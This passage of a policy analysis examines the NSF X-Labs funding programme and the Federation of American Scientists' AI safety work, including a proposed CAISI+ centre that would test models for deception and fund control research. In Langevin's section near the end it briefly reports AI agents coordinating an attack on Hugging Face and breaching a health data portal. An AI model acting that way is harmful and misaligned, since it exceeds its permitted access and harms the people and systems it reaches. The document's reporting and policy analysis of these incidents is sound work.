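NSF's version is narrower. On 14 May 2026 NSF announced $1.5 billion over the next decade for independent teams, starting with quantum systems and scientific instruments for sensing and imaging. That averages $150 million a year, which would support three to fifteen labs at a time at Watney's prices. According to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*, the first phase was due to begin in December 2026, and citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot hold senior posts.

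NSF pays teams when they reach agreed milestones, using "other transaction" agreements, which are flexible contracts outside the usual grant rules. Correa sees the milestone payments as an encouraging sign of accountability. But rigid milestones had already worked badly for the philanthropic FROs that he credits with preparing the way. NSF may be adopting the feature that gave those FROs the most trouble, depending largely on how freely it lets teams revise their targets.

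Correa also seems to overstate one result of the trial. He cites a 27-fold reduction in the cost of protein analysis, but the 27-fold gain that Marblestone and colleagues reported was in the number of samples per run. Larger runs should lower costs, but not necessarily by the same factor.

He describes the programme as two percent of NSF's budget, and elsewhere in the same essay as two percent of its research budget. The programme's average of $150 million a year is two percent of $7.5 billion, so the figure is reasonable for now. But the administration has proposed cutting NSF's funding by more than half, as R&D World reported in *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund generational breakthrough*. If Congress agreed and X-Labs kept its money, the programme's share would more than double.

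### Azoulay's objection

Pierre Azoulay, an MIT economist who studies how funding affects research, made the most substantial case against the programme in an essay in *Science*. Correa calls it a "careful case for skepticism" about whether government money is the right way to scale up independent labs. *The $1.5 Billion Fairy Tale* (Pacheco-Torgal, 2026) describes what is almost certainly the same essay in more detail, without naming its author. According to that account, institutes with block funding create new hierarchies rather than getting rid of bureaucracy, and they concentrate patronage in directors who answer to nobody. Grants, by the same account, are slow and conservative, but they let scientists move, give them several places to seek money and support graduate training.

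Pacheco-Torgal adds that a researcher with a grant can leave a bad director and take the money along, but someone on the staff of an institute can't.

Correa replies mainly with precedents, including Azoulay's own finding that the Howard Hughes model played a significant role in generating novel work. But Howard Hughes investigators generally stay at their universities, so their success is little evidence about labs outside universities. His example of NIH following suit is also wrong, because the Transformative Research Award he names supports proposed projects, while NIH's Pioneer Award supports individuals. The Allen Institute's atlas of gene activity in the mouse brain is better evidence, because a coordinated team at an independent institute produced something that later federal research relied on. However, the atlas was privately funded, and Azoulay's doubt is about government.

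The design of X-Labs partly addresses the objection. Teams paid by milestone for a limited time are less likely to become permanent fiefdoms than institutes with block grants, so the criticism applies more to Watney's plan than to what NSF announced. Correa also says that the labs should close once they reach their goals and that X-Labs should diversify NSF's portfolio without replacing ordinary grants. While the programme takes only two percent of the budget, that is probably enough to protect graduate training. But Watney hoped that Congress might eventually expand the programme to five or ten times its initial size, and Correa also writes about achieving scale. He doesn't explain who would train young scientists if independent labs took a much larger share.

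### University budgets and political control

Universities were more immediately worried about money. *NSF experiments with new kind of science funding* reported that NSF had not paid out all the funds Congress gave it and had stopped new awards to several prominent universities. In the same article, FAS's Erica Goldman said she didn't think X-Labs was a zero-sum game, but qualified this with a remark about the timing of the announcements.

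Correa writes that NSF is not diverting academic research money, because X-Labs is funded from the budget of the Technology, Innovation and Partnerships directorate (TIP), which Congress created in 2022 to help put research to use. This is a fair reply to the claim that other directorates are paying. But universities could still lose money, because they also take part in TIP's other programmes, which can't use the funds that go to X-Labs. Watney's plan openly proposed reallocating existing funds.

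Correa cites TIP's regional hubs, where $135 million attracted more than $2 billion in matching commitments, as evidence that its investments can succeed. Like the pledges at his White House launches, these commitments are promises rather than results. His more interesting argument is that universities have long covered the real cost of research from other income, that this arrangement is breaking down, and that X-Labs lets them try something else. NSF also presents the programme as an opportunity for universities. It might help a university that wins an award, but it does little for the rest.

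There are two political worries. Labs with so much independence might escape public scrutiny, and an administration that wants more control over grants might use a flexible contract to favour the labs it likes. Correa addresses the first by calling for light public reporting on what NSF funded and what came of it, though he concedes that the details are still to come. He says much less about favouritism. Reports on results would come only after the labs had been chosen, and milestone payments would give officials repeated chances to withhold money. He was aware of the wider danger, since he and Nelson had warned about the budget office's proposed rule only two weeks earlier. Published selection criteria and independent reviewers would be a more direct safeguard, but he doesn't call for either in his essay.

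### Ties that bear on independence

In the same essay, Correa credits "some sharp policy thinking" by Watney with helping X-Labs along. He doesn't mention that he is on the board of Watney's organisation, the Institute for Progress, although its website says so. The connection matters because the institute had a stake in X-Labs. hxstem's *The Institute for Progress and Science* notes that the programme resembles recommendations the institute had published in *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2025, and NSF acknowledges that think tanks informed the design.

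FAS also received money from NSF. In September 2025 it hosted an NSF-funded meeting between NSF officials and 32 leaders from philanthropy. Correa gave the opening remarks, followed by the head of TIP, the directorate that now runs X-Labs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Building Collaborations for Impact* (2026) reported that participants saw FROs as a promising vehicle for experiments. FAS spent $125,561 of TIP money in the year to June 2025, which is too little to make it dependent on the directorate. Correa had also been promoting FROs since 2020, so his support for X-Labs is unlikely to be a favour to a funder. Still, readers of his essay would have wanted to know about the meeting and the TIP money.

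Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, led a discussion at that meeting. He had joined the FAS board the same month. He will become interim chair in January 2027, succeeding Gilman Louie, a technology investor who has been chair since 2009 and will stay on as chair emeritus. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) says Garg has shaped science and technology policy for almost two decades, inside and outside government. He and Correa both worked on innovation at OSTP under Obama. As chief executive, Correa answers to the board, so he will report to a group led by a former colleague. One of Garg's first tasks is to find more board members.

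## How FAS took up artificial intelligence under Correa

The priorities Correa announced in 2021 did not include artificial intelligence. Five years later, more than 3,700 people applied for an FAS fellowship on AI safety, which aims to make AI systems reliable and prevent serious harm, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

### Research funding first, then safety

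FAS's first substantial AI work seems to date from 2023, and Divyansh Kaushik led it. He had been an FAS fellow since 2022 and became associate director for emerging technologies and national security in 2023, according to *Dr. Divyansh Kaushik*, a biography from BGS, the firm he joined afterwards. On 20 September 2023, he submitted a statement to the Senate energy committee about the Energy Department's investments in AI (Kaushik, 2023). Liam Alexander, a policy associate, then tracked the AI provisions in that year's spending bills (Federation of American Scientists, *Liam Alexander*). Both wrote about what government should fund, a familiar subject for FAS.

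A few months later, in February 2024, FAS took up AI safety by joining more than 200 organisations in a consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work out how to test AI systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024). The consortium supported the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FAS would soon argue for a much larger version of the institute.

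That spring FAS also asked outsiders for ideas that Congress could turn into law. FAS's *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation* argued that a closely divided Congress could still act, because most of the notable AI bills had sponsors from both parties. FAS published 15 memos. One, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents, as Robusto (2024) describes in *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists’ AI Legislation Policy Sprint*. FAS has returned to incident reporting several times since.

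The bills FAS endorsed that September dealt less with danger. The House science committee had just approved three of them, which would expand AI research at colleges serving minority students, provide guidance for small businesses, and fund AI scholarships and teacher training, but would not restrict what a company could build.

### The Future of Life Institute grant

The largest known grant for this work came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. It gave FAS $1.5 million for an 18-month study of how AI affects nuclear weapons, biological threats, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, according to FAS's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). The institute's records list the same sum. Jon Wolfsthal, who directed FAS's global risk programme,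 spoke for the project. The grant averages about $1 million a year, less than 4 percent of what FAS spent in the year to June 2024.

FAS held workshops with officials and experts and published a memo on each subject. The first, in June 2025, was about nuclear command and control, and the last three came out in January 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025). The final report, *Converging Risks*, assessed each danger by threat, vulnerability and consequence, and concluded that AI makes existing risks faster, larger and more complicated. FAS presented the report in May 2026 at a gala at the International Spy Museum in Washington. At the same event, FAS gave awards to a senator from each party, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, a youth campaigner and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

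FAS's presentation of the findings shows little sign that the funder's well-known position influenced them. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), Jedidah Isler, its chief science officer, said the work must begin with government capacity and coordination, which is far from calling for a pause. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, spoke with more urgency at the same event, warning that time to set up guardrails was running out quickly.

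FAS has also worked on fairness in AI. It began a two-year initiative with the Kapor Foundation on AI in areas such as housing, hiring and health care, according to its *Policy Sprint*. Ten memos on trust and fairness followed in June 2026, apparently from the same initiative. It is unclear how much Kapor gave.

### Advice to the Trump White House

In a March 2025 letter, FAS and 16 other organisations asked the White House to keep requiring agencies to publish detailed lists of how they use AI. Agencies had reported more than 1,700 uses at the end of 2024. The Department of Homeland Security reported 158 of these, classed 29 as high-risk, and explained how it was reducing the risks of 24 of those 29. The letter cited an executive order from Trump's first term as the origin of the lists, which was a sensible way to defend a rule that the Biden administration had since expanded.

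FAS also sent recommendations for the administration's AI Action Plan. When the plan came out in July 2025, FAS welcomed its support for interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) and for the focused research organisations that Correa had promoted since 2020. It said a proposed guide to help agencies buy AI "closely mirrors" one of its own ideas. It objected to limits on state AI rules and to the removal of diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk. It also warned that the plan would remain an aspiration without money, staff and deadlines, amid deep cuts to budgets and personnel across the government.

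The overlap doesn't show that FAS influenced the plan, because companies and other think tanks were also asking for interpretability research. An FAS memo on the subject cites several of them.

### The first AI safety fellows

Oliver Stephenson, then FAS's associate director for AI, and Clara Langevin, an AI policy specialist, worked on the first fellowship devoted to AI safety. It ran from January to June 2025 in partnership with the Aspen Institute. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) introduced the six fellows and their six memos.

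| Subject | Main request | Cost given |
|---|---|---|
| National testing centre | A much larger CAISI | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year |
| Defence purchasing | Standard tests before the Defense Department buys an AI model | $10 million more for testing |
| Nuclear weapons | A common method for judging the risks of adding AI | None |
| States and cities | Ten pilot projects on cybersecurity, energy use or privacy | $55 million over three years |
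| Interpretability | Federal research money, and a preference for interpretable systems in purchasing | None |
| Reliability and security research | A research consortium and a fellowship for young scientists | About $40 million a year for the fellowship |

The nuclear memo is closest to FAS's older work. Congress had already declared that AI must not weaken the principle that humans carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The fellow argued that this left a gap, because people tend to defer to machines, especially under pressure. An officer could formally make the decision while just accepting what the software reported. The fellow therefore wanted the military to test AI systems together with their operators, including operators who were tired or distracted.

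No known official document credits any of the six memos with a change in policy. The Action Plan endorsed interpretability a month after the fellow's memo on the subject, but FAS had already made the same case in its own comments.

### One proposal followed through: CAISI+

The plan for a national testing centre is the most detailed of the six. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, written by a fellow, proposed expanding CAISI into a body called CAISI+.

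The government couldn't independently test the most capable models or respond quickly to a crisis. CAISI had about $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's budget. Tests of Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could not rule out that it could help a novice make biological weapons.

CAISI+ would stay within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It would test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour such as deception, and fund research on keeping AI under control. The law would also make its director the president's principal adviser on AI risk, with the right to put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials.

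Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone holding the weights has to protect them from foreign governments, and the fellow cited experts who thought no existing data centre was secure enough. CAISI+ would therefore need a computing facility cut off from outside networks. It could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its large models. Less sensitive tests could run on Energy Department computers.

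The fellow was much more cautious about legal powers. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. In the memo, the fellow asked the White House to review existing laws, such as the Defense Production Act, and to tell Congress where it might need new ones. These might include a right of access to models, or subpoena powers like those of the board that investigates transport accidents. Until Congress acted on such a review, a company could refuse to cooperate with CAISI+, just as it can with CAISI.

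The annual budget would be roughly seven to fifteen times what CAISI had. The fellow wanted a five-year authorisation from Congress, an outside review after three years, and full capacity by early 2027, so work had to start immediately.

The Action Plan gave CAISI more to do, but FAS later reported, in a memo on Executive Order 14409, that the center still had a very limited budget despite a lot of lobbying for more. The early 2027 target now looks out of reach. The order set up a classified process for assessing the hacking abilities of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at a given time. Developers are asked to give the government up to 30 days of access before they release a model to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has the final say on which models the process covers, and NIST is only consulted.

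The memo's author objected that the NSA both helps write the tests and decides which models meet the threshold. The author proposed giving the testing to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, at a cost of $30–75 million in the first year. The author thought CAISI lacked the staff to finish tests in 30 days and the standing to work among security agencies. The research centres would be independent of AI companies but much less independent of government, since they are sponsored by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The author conceded that they are "not perfectly insulated".

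### The 2026 cohort

The second AI safety cohort started on 30 September 2026 and ends on 28 February 2027. Its projects include improving the evaluation of frontier models for government use, strengthening biosecurity and expanding the AI safety workforce. If FAS chose about as many fellows as in 2025, it accepted roughly one in 600 applicants.

The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* pays fellows $5,000 for about five hours a week, or a little over 100 hours in total. FAS looks for people early or midway through their careers who know the subject but have little experience of government, and trains them to find the officials who could adopt their idea. Each fellow writes a memo. The memos are to be launched in Washington in late February, so it is too early to judge the results. FAS doesn't name a funder in its call for applications.

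A hundred hours is enough to write a good memo and meet some of the people who matter, but it is very little time to get a law passed. Success therefore depends largely on whether fellows continue the work afterwards or FAS staff take it over. Staff turnover makes it harder for FAS to take over. Kaushik and Alexander have left, and FAS's *Oliver Stephenson* describes him as a former associate director.

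### Langevin's case for many policies at once

Langevin announced the new fellows in an FAS article published on 26 October 2026. She argued that dangers people had treated as hypothetical had begun to happen. Hundreds of OpenAI agents, programs that act on their own, had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Another OpenAI agent had got into the data portal of Australia's public health system. Anthropic had limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

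Langevin then mentioned three responses. A bipartisan bill in Congress raised the possibility of government shutting down dangerous systems. Leading scientists had called for an international body to contain AI risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to pace development at the frontier, with independent evaluators inside AI companies and common safety standards. Langevin didn't reject any of these but argued that no single proposal could cover every problem. She said government also needed credible tests, safeguards against misuse, talks with rival countries, updated laws, more expertise and the ability to recover from incidents.

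FAS takes a similar view of Congress, which it has said "needs nerds." It has backed a proposal to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on technical questions until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. FAS argues that members shouldn't have to learn about a technology only from the people selling it. It has kept the office's archive online for decades.

The best argument for this approach is that the bolder proposals depend on it. An official with the power to shut down a system has to know which system is dangerous, and an international body would need people who could check what countries and companies told it. Amodei's plan relies on outside evaluators. The Institute for Progress also considers CAISI well placed to prepare government for advanced AI, and reports that the federal cybersecurity agency still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. Correa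 sits on the institute's board, so its support isn't entirely independent. More expertise would be useful whichever way the larger debate goes, and both parties can vote for it.

But Langevin's list has no order of priority, and Congress has limited time and money. She also doesn't say what government should do when a test shows that a model is too dangerous to release. FAS's own memo on the executive order shows why that matters. Its author warned that developers might stay out of a voluntary scheme, leaving government unable to test the models that worried it most. Expertise doesn't solve that problem unless government also has some power to compel developers. A shutdown law would at least provide that power, even if officials used it clumsily at first.

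*Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), another FAS publication, is hard to reconcile with the article. In it, Sam Weiss Evans argued that dozens of agencies share responsibility for biological threats with almost no central coordination, and that piecemeal fixes create "the illusion of progress". Evans wanted one framework for a dedicated agency. The publication mentions AI only in passing, and Langevin's mix of policies could include a strong agency of this kind. But if scattered responsibility has failed in biosecurity, a long list of separate AI policies could fail in the same way unless someone is in charge of them.

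### What Correa himself has said

Correa's known statements on AI are short, and most appear in FAS press releases. In February 2024 he said FAS wanted to help "ensure AI safety keeps pace with rapid advances" and that rigorous analysis of AI's effects was essential for public trust. When he endorsed the three House bills that September, he praised them for supporting safe development, spreading the benefits more fairly and investing in talent. In March 2025 he defended the published lists of government AI uses as a way to understand how much public services relied on AI.

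In his fullest statement on AI, which came with the Future of Life Institute grant, Correa compared it with the atomic bomb, which had led scientists to found FAS. He said the aim was for people's ability to understand and manage AI to advance along with the technology. By May 2026 he thought AI was "already outpacing our expectations" and saw an urgent need to bring together experts from different fields.

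These remarks show that Correa takes the risks seriously and favours expertise as the response. He doesn't say in them how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, whether development should slow down, or how hard it will be to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. His staff have gone further. Kaushik spoke of alignment with human values in the press release where Correa spoke of public trust, and the Federation of American Scientists later wrote that AI had "supercharged" nuclear and other existential risks. Running the organisation doesn't mean that Correa shares either view.

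In his own essays, Correa treats AI as a reason to reform science. In June 2026, he and Christofer Nelson listed AI governance among the challenges that call for a more responsive research system, alongside biotechnology, energy security and community health. In his August conversation about research institutions, Correa said the country was in the middle of a "technological revolution that will upend lots of things" and that this created an opportunity for change. He probably meant AI, though he didn't name it. The change he had in mind was making agencies such as the National Science Foundation more experimental.
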